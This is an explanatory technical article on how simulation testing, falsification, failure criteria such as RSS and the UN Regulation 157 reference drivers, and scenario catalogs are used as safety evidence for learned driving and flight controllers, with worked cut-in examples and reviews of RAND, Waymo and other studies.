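# Simulation Testing and Falsification as Safety Evidence for Learned Driving and Flight Controllers

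## What simulation testing of a learned controller is and why it is needed

Simulation testing of a learned controller means running the driving or flight software in a computer model of its surroundings and checking each run against a precise statement of what the software must or must not do. A learned controller is software that sets steering, speed or flight commands and that engineers have trained, wholly or partly, from data or by trial and error. Examples include a neural network that turns camera images directly into braking commands and a hand-written motion planner that relies on a trained network to predict where other cars are heading. Engineers can learn little about such software from its source code, because much of its behaviour depends on numerical weights set during training, so they mostly have to run it to find out what it does.

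The tests that matter most are closed-loop, meaning that the controller's actions change what it observes next. If the simulated car brakes, the car ahead is farther away in the next batch of sensor data. An open-loop test lacks this feedback. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) ran an open-loop test in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, using a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They generated simulated images of a runway at various distances and glide-slope angles and recorded whether the network missed the runway. The network's output had no effect on the next image. This is a fair way to measure a detector, but it doesn't show whether the aircraft would have recovered from a miss a second later.

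Closing the loop has a price. A failure is now a whole sequence of events, and the number of possible sequences explodes with their length, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out. (Cyber-physical systems are software and machinery that interact over time, such as cars, aircraft and robots.)

A test result also means little without the conditions the system was built for, called its operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, includes weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features among these conditions. A motorway system might have an ODD of divided roads, no ice and speeds up to 130 km/h. Under guidance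 from the University of York, the developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely inside its ODD, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a minimum-risk condition. A developer who cannot show that the system is safe enough inside the ODD may have to narrow it.

### The cut-in, and three ways to describe it

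One manoeuvre will serve as the example throughout. The controlled car travels along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). A slower car, doing 20 metres per second, moves out of the next lane into the space 40 metres ahead of it. The closing speed is 10 metres per second, so if neither car changes speed they collide after 4 seconds. This is the time to collision, which the European Commission defines for the straight-line case in the same way, as the gap divided by the relative speed. The severity of the cut-in, x, is its inverse:

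x = closing speed / gap = 10 / 40 = 0.25 per second

The inverse, x, is easier to work with because it falls to zero as the closing speed shrinks, while the time to collision grows to infinity. A larger x always means less time to react, but it is still a crude measure. A closing speed of 5 metres per second at a gap of 20 metres also gives x = 0.25, yet the steady braking needed to avoid contact (the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap) is 0.625 metres per second squared, half the 1.25 needed in the earlier example. A real campaign would vary the gap and both speeds separately, along with the sideways motion, the road surface and many other conditions.

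Engineers describe a situation like this at three levels of detail. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) introduced these levels because different stages of development have contradictory requirements. Experts need plain language to discuss hazards, whereas a test bench needs exact values in a machine-readable format.

- A functional scenario is a description in words: a slower car cuts in ahead of the controlled car on a motorway.
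- A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges, for example a gap of 5 to 100 metres and speeds of 15 to 36 metres per second. It can add conditions, such as that the other car must be the slower one, and probabilities for the values.
- A concrete scenario fixes every value: 30 and 20 metres per second, 40 metres.

Translating a scenario from words to parameters takes some care. In the example that Menzel and colleagues carry through all three levels, a car follows a truck through a bend, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. A simulator can run only concrete scenarios, and a logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many of them, so a person or an algorithm has to choose which ones to run.

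Menzel and colleagues did not make clear whether a concrete scenario fixes only the starting conditions or the whole course of events, a gap that Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) try to close in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*. The difference is large in a closed-loop test. Before the run, the description fixes the starting scene but leaves the behaviour of the controlled car open. After the run, there is a complete history, from the cut-in to the collision or near miss, but it describes only the version of the controller that was tested. A developer who retrains the controller can reuse the starting conditions, but the old histories do not describe the retrained version.

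A scenario alone does not define what counts as passing or failing. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) follows the standard ISO/PAS 21448 in using "test case" only for a scenario together with pass and fail criteria.

### Why road miles do not suffice

The obvious alternative to simulation is to drive the car on real roads and count what goes wrong. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far it would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

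Suppose that a car has the same small probability F of a fatal failure in every mile. Its reliability per mile is R = 1 − F, and the probability of driving n miles without a failure is Rⁿ. A car exactly as dangerous as the benchmark could still get through a short test by luck. To claim with confidence C that the car is no worse than the benchmark, the developer has to drive far enough for the probability of such luck to fall to 1 − C. Solving for the distance gives

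n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C = 0.95 and F = 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the minimum distance n is about 275 million miles, driven without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles under the general version of the formula.

Kalra and Paddock also asked two harder questions, how far the fleet must drive to pin down its failure rate and how far to show that it beats human drivers, and repeated all three for injuries and crashes:

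| What the test drive has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures (95% confidence) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' (95% confidence, 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

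The distances for injuries and crashes are much shorter, but the few million miles in the first row apply only to a car that never fails. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot supply enough evidence of safety before release, for either deaths or injuries. They think only the crash rate might be assessed this way, and even that may take years.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, like Mobileye and Volvo, relied on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not apply to the 275 million miles, which come from the binomial distribution. It does apply to the longer distances, but probably has little effect on them. The RAND figure it cites, 5 billion miles, implies about 43 deaths at the assumed rate, and Kalra and Paddock use the Gaussian approximation only above 30 deaths. In *Autonomous Vehicle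 Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the RAND work mentions neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, its predecessors in aerospace, who wrote almost a quarter of a century earlier. In the same exchange, Phil Koopman called the calculation dated because later work has explored the limits of what it can support.

Some of those limits follow from the formula, which counts all miles equally, even though driving on an empty road at noon tests very little. The formula also assumes that the controller is fixed. Retraining produces, strictly speaking, a different controller, and it is debatable how many of the old miles still count. A larger fleet would shorten the testing (1,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in about 15 months), but it would also put more cars on public roads before their safety has been established.

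Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the methods that should supplement road testing, and warn that uncertainty will remain even with these methods. A simulated crash hurts nobody, and a developer can repeat the same cut-in with a gap one metre shorter or skip the uneventful hours. Failure-free simulated runs bound a failure rate by the same kind of arithmetic as failure-free road tests, but the bound applies only to the simulated world.

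### Three questions a campaign can ask

Corso and colleagues describe every such test in terms of a system, an environment and a set of disturbances. The disturbances are whatever the tester may vary, such as the moment of the cut-in, how hard the other car brakes afterwards, and noise in the sensors. Here w is one complete sequence of disturbances, f(w) is the history the simulator produces from it, and ψ is the set of histories that meet the specification. The tester treats the controller as a black box, feeding in disturbances and observing the resulting histories.

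**Is there any failure?** Falsification searches for some w for which f(w) lies outside ψ, and one counterexample is enough to show that the system can fail. The counterexample may be worthless, however, if the failure was unavoidable. A car that cuts in 3 metres ahead at a closing speed of 15 metres per second leaves 0.2 seconds, which is too little time for any controller or driver to avoid a collision. A search that finds no failure is also hard to interpret. Corso and colleagues would accept a system as safe if no failure is found after "adequate exploration" of the disturbances, but the main difficulty is deciding how much exploration is adequate.

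To find the **most likely failure**, the tester also needs p(w), a model of how probable each sequence of disturbances is in real operation, and looks for the failing w with the highest p(w). If gentle cut-ins are more common than violent ones, that failure will be near the mildest cut-in that still ends in a collision, which is more useful to an engineer than the 3-metre case.

**How often do failures occur?** The failure probability is the total probability of all the disturbances that lead to failure:

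P(fail) = E[1{f(w) ∉ ψ}]

The expression in braces is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and E averages it over p(w). In the cut-in example, this average is the share of cut-ins too severe for the controller. Corso and colleagues single out this number as important for acceptance and certification. It also depends most on p(w), since an error in the assumed traffic directly affects the result.

Moss and colleagues note that estimating the probability of failure answers the other two questions with little extra work, because the estimate requires knowing where the failures lie and how probable each one is. They built their method for the runway detector on that observation, and reported using it to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification of the aircraft's machine-learning components. Falsification is still useful early in development, when failures are plentiful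 and the software changes every week, because a quick counterexample is often all a developer wants.

### Formal verification and the safety case

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets its specification for every input in a stated set. Suppose a simple hand-written rule makes the controlled car brake at 5 metres per second squared, starting one second after another car cuts in, until it is no longer closing in. If the other car holds its speed, the two never touch as long as the gap in metres exceeds v + v²/10, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. For v = 10, the gap must exceed 20 metres. A few lines of algebra cover every combination of gap and speed, which no number of simulation runs can do. But the proof applies only to the model, so it doesn't cover a wet road on which the brakes deliver less than 5 metres per second squared. The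 algebra also becomes unmanageable if a large neural network replaces the rule. Corso and colleagues observe that engineers can formally verify properties of small networks, but that networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large because a proof has to account for every possible execution.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a top-level claim into narrower ones (for example, that the car handles cut-ins within its ODD, or that the simulator reproduces braking accurately enough) and supports each with evidence such as test results, proofs or road data. One standard for "acceptably safe" comes from the European Commission's regulation, under which a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. In June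 2026 the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems and built it around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must support their claims with simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and UN News (2026) reports that their virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

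### The steps of a campaign

Corso and colleagues list four steps: define the safety property, choose a cost function (a score of how close a run came to failure, used to guide the search), choose an algorithm, and run it until it finds a counterexample or has covered the space well enough. These steps are the core of the work, but a campaign meant to persuade an authority needs others before and after them. If a serious failure appears at any point, the developer usually changes the controller and repeats the tests.

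1. Write the specification, including which collisions a competent driver would have avoided.
2. Build a catalog of scenarios from the ODD, crash records and recorded traffic.
3. Write the scenarios in a language that a simulator can run.
4. Check the simulator against reality for the purpose at hand. This comes before the search, because a search algorithm finds flaws in the simulator as readily as flaws in the controller.
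5. Search for failures, and then for the most likely ones.
6. Estimate how often failures would occur, and find out how far the estimate moves when the assumed traffic changes.
7. State what the tests covered and what they left out.
8. Set the results beside whatever formal proofs exist for the same system, and present the whole to the authority as part of the safety case.

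## Deciding what counts as a failure

The simplest specification for a driving controller is that it must never be in a collision, but no controller can meet it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car boxed in on all sides, which cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it. A controller can also drive badly without colliding. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) reconstructed 38 near-crashes on American roads in which a slower car had cut in ahead of the driver. They then simulated each one with the driver's car continuing at constant speed instead of braking to avoid the other car. The cars still did not touch in 14 of the 38, so a test that counted only collisions would have passed a controller that did nothing in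 those cases.

A usable specification therefore has to excuse some collisions and fail some runs that end without one. Engineers mostly do this with thresholds on how close a run came to a collision, with formal rules about distance, or by simulating what a competent driver would have done in the same place. (They can also write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or eventually hold, which gives each run a score for how nearly it broke the requirement.)

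### Surrogate measures

A surrogate measure stands in for the collision itself. The most familiar is time to collision, and a developer might fail any run in which it drops below 1 second. This measure misses some tailgating, because a car travelling 5 metres behind another at exactly the same speed has an infinite time to collision. Time headway is the time the rear car needs to cover the gap, which in this example is 0.17 seconds at 30 metres per second. It detects this kind of tailgating but does not account for closing speed.

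*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) also uses the brake threat number, which measures how hard it would be to avoid contact by braking. Zero means no threat, and a value above 1 means braking cannot prevent the collision. A run fails if the number reaches 0.8.

The thresholds of 0.8 and 1 second do not come from physics, and a surrogate measure can miss collisions altogether. In one simulation study, one of the driver models collided in 538 runs, but its time to collision fell below 1 second in only 457. Time to collision was calculated only when the other car was in front, and some of the cars that cut in hit the controlled car from the side.

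Aviation's usual criterion is also a surrogate. In simulation studies of collision avoidance, a near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet (152 metres) apart horizontally and less than 100 feet (30 metres) apart vertically. Two airliners with 35-metre wingspans can meet this definition with more than 100 metres of air between them. The FAA uses the term more loosely in incident reports, to mean a separation of less than 500 feet or a pilot's report that a collision hazard existed. An aircraft passing 300 feet directly above another would therefore count as a near mid-air collision in the incident records but not in the simulation.

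### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces the threshold with a rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a mathematical reading of the duty of care that the law places on drivers. They also wanted a car that followed it to be able to get anywhere, which rules out assuming the worst of everybody else. The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. For two cars travelling in the same direction, it becomes a minimum distance:

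d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

(or zero, if the result is negative). Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. After that it brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at b_max at most. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its stopping distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. (*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) attributes a to the front car, which cannot be right, because the formula adds aρ to the speed of the rear one.)

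With ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs a gap of about 86 metres behind a car travelling at 20. The 40-metre gap in the cut-in from the previous section is less than half that.

A gap below d_min is not yet a failure of the controlled car, since the other driver created it. As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains, a car that is too close must make a "proper response", a predefined evasive manoeuvre, within its response time. In the cut-in, that means braking at b_min or harder. If a collision follows, whoever did not respond properly is responsible under RSS.

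According to Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, such rules are attractive because obeying them guarantees collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem. The theorem holds only under its assumptions, one of which concerns the other drivers. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes the world without collisions as one in which all agents follow the rules, and a driver who cuts in too close has already broken them. Cautious parameters also require longer gaps between cars. When both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the safe distance is 55 metres with a response time of 0.5 seconds and 77 metres with a response time of 1 second. On a busy motorway, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that size.

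### The driver model in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h. These systems must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide what is preventable, the regulation offers as guidance two simulated drivers, meant to represent a "competent and careful" human (a legal standard that a later section takes up). The simpler of the two can only brake. In a cut-in it works like this:

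1. The other car's centre moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. Up to that point the model treats the movement as ordinary wandering.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
4. Deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, on a dry road.

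Suppose the other car is 10 metres per second slower and holds its speed. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the driver brakes and by another 5.5 metres while the deceleration builds up. It shrinks by a final 3.9 metres under full braking before the two cars' speeds match. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres.

- **From a 20-metre gap**, the driver hits the other car at about 3.8 metres per second (14 km/h). The collision counts as unpreventable, and the model excuses a controller that also collides.
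- **From a 25-metre gap**, the driver stops closing in with 4 metres to spare. A controller that collides here has failed.

The verdict for the 25-metre case depends on when the 2-second condition applies, because the time to collision starts at 2.5 seconds. Olleja and colleagues apply the condition after the 1.15-second reaction time. By then 13.5 metres remain and the time to collision is 1.35 seconds, so the driver brakes at once. If the reaction time started only when the time to collision fell to 2 seconds, the driver would begin reacting at 20 metres and crash exactly as in the other case.

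The main text of the regulation also has a cut-in rule that involves no simulated driver. When a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than v/12 + 0.35 seconds when that car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The rule applies if the slower car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For v = 10, the threshold is 1.18 seconds. In the 20-metre case, a car 1.8 metres wide that moves sideways at 1.2 metres per second in a 3.5-metre lane reaches this point 1.35 seconds before collision, so the system must avoid a collision that the simulated driver cannot. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that, under the regulation, automated systems are expected to prevent some, but not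 all, of the collisions that a competent human could not.

The other simulated driver, the fuzzy safety model, predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the risk. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and at up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent.

### Waymo's NIEON model and the fatal crashes

Human reaction times depend on how the danger develops, and Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, built its reference model to reflect this. The model, called NIEON, represents a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. Its response time depends on how long the evidence of danger takes to build up, a relationship that Waymo fitted to data on real drivers who were watching the road. It then brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared and can also swerve. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated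 Driving System* that no human driver is this consistent.

They began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know what the work was for, reconstructed 91 of them, and 72 met the study's conditions on vehicle type, road layout and speed limit. Waymo then put its driving software in the place of the people involved. In 52 simulations it replaced the driver who had made the first unexpected move, and all 52 collisions disappeared. In 39 it replaced the driver who had to respond:

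- In 3, another vehicle struck the Waymo car from behind, and nothing it did could have helped.
- In 20, the software avoided the collision without any urgent manoeuvre.
- In 16, it had to brake hard or swerve.

Scanlon and colleagues ran NIEON only on the last 16. The Waymo software avoided 12 of these collisions (75%) and NIEON avoided 10 (62.5%). The estimated risk of serious injury fell by 93% with the software and by 84% with NIEON. The version that SAE International scheduled for publication in April 2026 has the same figures.

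A difference of two crashes in sixteen could easily be chance. The stronger evidence is that the software had the lower injury risk in all six cases where NIEON crashed, mainly because it responded earlier. But Waymo owns the software, the simulator and the reference model. The crashes also involved only human drivers, so the study provides little evidence about mistakes that only a machine would make.

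### One gap, several verdicts

Two controllers in the earlier 20-metre gap example both brake at a constant 6 metres per second squared. Controller A starts braking 0.9 seconds after the other car leaves its normal path and stops closing in with 2.7 metres left. Controller B starts after 1.2 seconds and hits the other car at a relative speed of 2 metres per second. All response times in the table are measured from the moment the other car leaves its normal path. RSS requires braking of at least 5 metres per second squared.

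| Criterion | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | Pass | Fail |
| Time to collision never below 1 second | Fail (0.94 seconds) | Fail |
| RSS with a response time of 1 second | Pass | Fail |
| RSS with a response time of 0.5 seconds | Fail | Fail |
| UN simulated driver | Pass | Excused, since the driver also collides |
| UN cut-in rule (other car moving sideways at 1.2 m/s) | Pass | Fail |

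The criterion can also change which of several controllers looks best. De Gelder and Op den Camp took 362 cut-ins that drones had filmed on German motorways and simulated each with ten starting headways, from 2 seconds down to 0.2. They ran four driver models through the resulting 3,620 cases and counted the failures:

| Driver model | Collisions | Time to collision below 1 second | Brake threat number of 0.8 or more |
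|---|---|---|---|
| UN cut-in rule, turned into a driver | 349 | 2,249 | 2,481 |
| UN simulated driver | 538 | 457 | 677 |
| RSS | 266 | 157 | 329 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 387 | 205 | 476 |

The UN simulated driver is the worst of the four when failure means a collision. The driver built from the cut-in rule is far worse when failure means a time to collision below 1 second, failing in 62% of runs. That driver waits until the time to collision falls to the rule's threshold and brakes 0.35 seconds later. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it starts braking with 0.83 seconds left, so it has already failed the 1-second test. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) labels a car unsafe whenever its time to collision is below the same threshold, whereas the regulation exempts the system from the rule in that case.

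### Is the bar too low or too high?

A reference driver that reacts too slowly would set a standard that allows collisions ordinary people avoid. Olleja and colleagues found this fault in the simpler UN driver when they tested it on their 38 near-crashes. It braked later than the human had in 27 of the 34 events in which it reacted, with a median delay of 0.5 seconds. It crashed in 3 of the 24 events where doing nothing would have led to a crash. In all three, the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model responds only to that car's position and then waits a fixed time before braking, however abrupt the manoeuvre.

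The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because a near-crash is an event in which the driver avoided contact. The effect is probably small, since only 3 of the 685 events from which the sample was drawn were crashes. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues suspect that the group's driving was average or worse. The standard is therefore too low for fast cut-ins.

The fuzzy safety model errs the other way, by setting too high a standard. It never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, by more than 2 seconds in five of them, and once for a car two lanes away. If it slows down for a harmless drift that later turns into a sudden cut-in, it may avoid a crash that no careful human could have avoided, and the controller would have to avoid it too. The high standard is mostly a problem for the manufacturer, unless the controller ends up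 braking for every drift and surprising the cars behind. The evidence that the standard is too high is also weaker, because the sample contained no crashes and so could not show the limit of what careful humans can avoid.

NIEON has a different weakness because it takes over at the speed and position the Waymo software has chosen. Software that approached junctions too fast would therefore make NIEON perform worse too. In one of the Chandler crashes, NIEON had a higher injury risk than the original driver, who had been travelling slightly slower than the Waymo software. Waymo can also adjust how quickly the model responds, which *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares to choosing a different percentile of human drivers. The company bases that choice on the level of risk it considers acceptable, so anyone judging a pass against NIEON needs to know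 which setting Waymo used.

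## Building a catalog of scenarios

Developers have to choose which scenarios to simulate before they can check the results against the specification. Each entry in a scenario catalog should record what happens, where the entry came from and, if known, how often the situation occurs in real operation. They take entries from crash records, recordings of ordinary traffic and experts' analysis of what might go wrong. Each source leaves out something different, so large catalogs usually combine them.

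### Crash records

The usual starting point in the United States is a list from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) sorts an estimated 5.9 million police-reported crashes from 2004 into 37 scenarios, covering only crashes that involved at least one light vehicle, such as a car, van or pickup truck. It goes through the scenarios in a fixed order and assigns each crash to the first one that fits. Loss of control comes early in the order, so a driver who skids on a bend and hits the car ahead counts under loss of control, not as a rear-end crash. This avoids double counting, but a different order would give different scenario totals.

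The closest match to the cut-in is a vehicle changing lanes among traffic going the same way, which accounts for about 338,000 crashes, or 5.7% of the total. That is frequent enough to include the manoeuvre in the catalog, but the crash records lack the detail needed to write a test. They include the weather, the road surface and the posted speed limit, but not the gap or the closing speed. What the driver did to try to avoid the crash is unknown for 65% of the vehicles.

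Scenario priorities also depend on whether one counts crashes or the harm they cause. Hitting a stopped car is the most common scenario, with 975,000 crashes. Losing control while driving along normally accounts for only 529,000 crashes but leads to the loss of about twice as many years of life and working capacity (478,000 against 240,000). An update, *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019), arranges 36 scenarios into nine groups, which cover 94% of fatal crashes and 89% of all police-reported crashes.

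Investigators can recover more detail by reconstructing individual crashes. Germany's In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS) sends teams to around 2,000 crashes a year near Hanover and Dresden, where they measure tyre marks, damage and the final positions of the vehicles. If a car skidded to a stop over a distance d at a deceleration a, its speed at the start of the skid was

v = √(2ad)

A 30-metre skid implies an initial speed of 19 m/s if the car decelerated at 6 m/s², and 22 m/s if it decelerated at 8 m/s². A reconstruction therefore gives a range of possible histories, even if the simulation uses only one. GIDAS also includes only crashes in which someone was hurt.

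The larger bias is that crash records contain only the situations people failed to handle. A violent cut-in that an alert driver avoided leaves no police report, and neither do many minor collisions. The records also omit mistakes peculiar to machines, such as braking for a shadow. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix and found a markedly different mix of collisions from the national statistics for human drivers. Rear-end crashes are among the most common for people, yet the Waymo software ran into the back of another vehicle only once, in a simulated continuation of a real event in which a driver cut in and immediately braked. A developer who allotted tests in proportion to human crashes would run many tests of a situation the software already handled well. ISO's *Road vehicles — Pre-crash classification systems*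 (2025) surveys systems for classifying pre-crash situations but leaves test scenarios for automated driving out of its scope.

### Recorded traffic

Naturalistic data are recordings of people driving as they normally do, filmed from above or logged by instruments in their own cars. The highD dataset, published in 2018, is a much-used example. Drones filmed six stretches of German motorway for 16.5 hours in total and captured about 110,000 vehicles, which made about 5,600 lane changes. Extracting cut-ins from recordings of this kind takes several steps:

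1. Assign every vehicle to a lane in every frame.
2. Flag each vehicle that moves into another lane and becomes the new leader of a car already there.
3. Trace its path backwards to where the sideways movement began and forwards to where it ended.
4. Record the gap, both speeds and the sideways speed at a fixed moment, such as when the front tyre crosses the lane marking.
5. Fit a probability distribution to the recorded values.

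The engineer's choices affect the result. For example, the engineer has to decide whether a car that moves into the lane 150 metres ahead counts as a cut-in. The distribution must also preserve how the values depend on each other. Drivers may accept a short gap when the closing speed is low, so fitting gap and speed separately will generate combinations that rarely occur on the road.

The weakness of these recordings is that dangerous events are scarce. The vehicles in highD covered about 44,500 kilometres between them. At the American rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, one would expect 0.05 crashes over that distance. Severe cut-ins are almost as hard to find. Suppose that the severity x (closing speed divided by gap) follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05 per second:

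P(severity > x) = e^(−x / 0.05)

The cut-in at 40 metres has x = 0.25, and about one cut-in in 150 would be worse. The 20-metre gap in which the simpler UN simulated driver crashed has x = 0.5, and only one in 22,000 would be worse. Even if all 5,600 lane changes in highD were cut-ins, probably none would be that severe. The cases that matter most therefore have to come from extending the fitted curve beyond the data, and an error there carries over into any failure rate estimated from it.

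Events missing from a recording may still be fairly common. A kind of cut-in that never appeared among De Gelder and Op den Camp's 362 could still make up to 0.8% of all cut-ins (at 95% confidence), by the same arithmetic as for failure-free miles.

Drones also fly mostly by day and in good weather. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of scenario generation, lists the drone dataset highD as daytime motorway data. Instrumented cars record at night and in rain, but each one covers only its own surroundings, and the volunteers who drive them may not be typical drivers.

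### Expert analysis

Experts can add situations that nobody has recorded. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a common form of hazard analysis, they list the commands a controller can give and ask how each could be unsafe. A command might be missing when needed, given when not needed, badly timed, or too short or too long. For the cut-in, the controller might fail to brake because the software still places the other car in the next lane, brake for a car that only drifts towards the line, or release the brakes too soon. Each of these is a functional scenario, and the first two are failures of perception that a crash database would not contain. However, the lists get long, and Hodge, Paterson and Alexander point out in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) that only a small share of the scenarios are rare edge cases.

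PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway automation, gave such lists a structure. Its model divides a driving situation into six layers, which experts can fill in one by one:

| Layer | Possible entry for the cut-in |
|---|---|
| Road | Three lanes on a left-hand bend |
| Structures around the road | A noise barrier that limits the view |
| Temporary changes to either | Roadworks that narrow the lanes |
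| Moving objects | A slower car moves in 40 metres ahead |
| Environmental conditions | Rain and a low sun |
| Digital information | An outdated speed limit in the map |

*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) describes how the project used this structure to break a continuous test space into manageable logical scenarios. The number of combinations still grows quickly. Five options in each of the six layers give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, even before counting different speeds and gaps.

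ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022 for scenario-based safety evaluation, also starts from a structured list. For motorway traffic, evaluators can combine three road layouts (main carriageway, merge and exit), two manoeuvres by the controlled car (keeping its lane or changing it) and four by other vehicles (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating and braking) to get 24 functional scenarios. They then determine which collisions are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, as under UN Regulation No. 157. They can use recorded traffic to set the limits of what is foreseeable.

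What counts as "foreseeable" is largely a matter of judgment. Under the exponential curve above, 99% of cut-ins have a severity below 0.23 per second and 99.9% are below 0.35. A developer who sets the limit at 99.9% has to include the 40-metre cut-in. One who sets it at 99% can leave it out, although one cut-in in 150 is more severe and a frequent motorway driver would meet such cases regularly.

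A structured list makes it easy to see which combinations have no test, but only combinations of the layers and options that people chose to include. If nobody thought of a scooter rider who leaves a pedestrian crossing and turns into traffic, the list won't show that a test for this case is missing.

### How Waymo combines the sources

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* describes a catalog that draws on all three sources and covers only conflicts that another road user starts. The engineers first wrote a small language to describe road users, their starting and ending positions, traffic signals, road features and manoeuvres. They generated the combinations and removed those that the ODD excludes or that cannot lead to a conflict, such as two cars from opposite directions both turning right. They used national crash databases to check that no known type of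 crash was missing, and took realistic speeds and accelerations from recordings of human drivers and of traffic around Waymo's own vehicles. Finally, they added conflicts that Waymo's test vehicles had encountered on the road.

To prepare to operate in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo began with its catalog for suburban Chandler. It dropped roundabouts and faster roads, which the new ODD did not include, and added light rail crossings. Recordings from the new areas showed other gaps in the catalog. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler. Scooter and skateboard riders passing close and fast were 17 times as frequent in the new areas. The engineers therefore staged new scenes on a test track, including a pedestrian who breaks out of a crowd and another who jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

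The engineers also selected scenarios for difficulty, because those in which the NIEON reference driver always or never crashes provide little evidence about whether the Waymo software is better. They varied NIEON's response time and tested whether its collision rate in each group of scenarios changed by a statistically significant amount. If it didn't, they collected more scenarios for that group.

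The resulting catalog had over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48% of the scenarios involved pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo then checked the catalog against 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the vehicle would otherwise have collided. The catalog did not cover 106 of these events (25%), 46 of which involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways.

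Waymo added the missing scenarios and describes the process as converging on a representative set. A single review cannot show convergence, which would require the missing share to fall in later reviews of new events under the same rule for what counts as covered. The 419 events also came only from moments when a test driver intervened. Still, reporting that a quarter of the relevant events were missing gives an assessor much more useful information than reporting only the size of the catalog.

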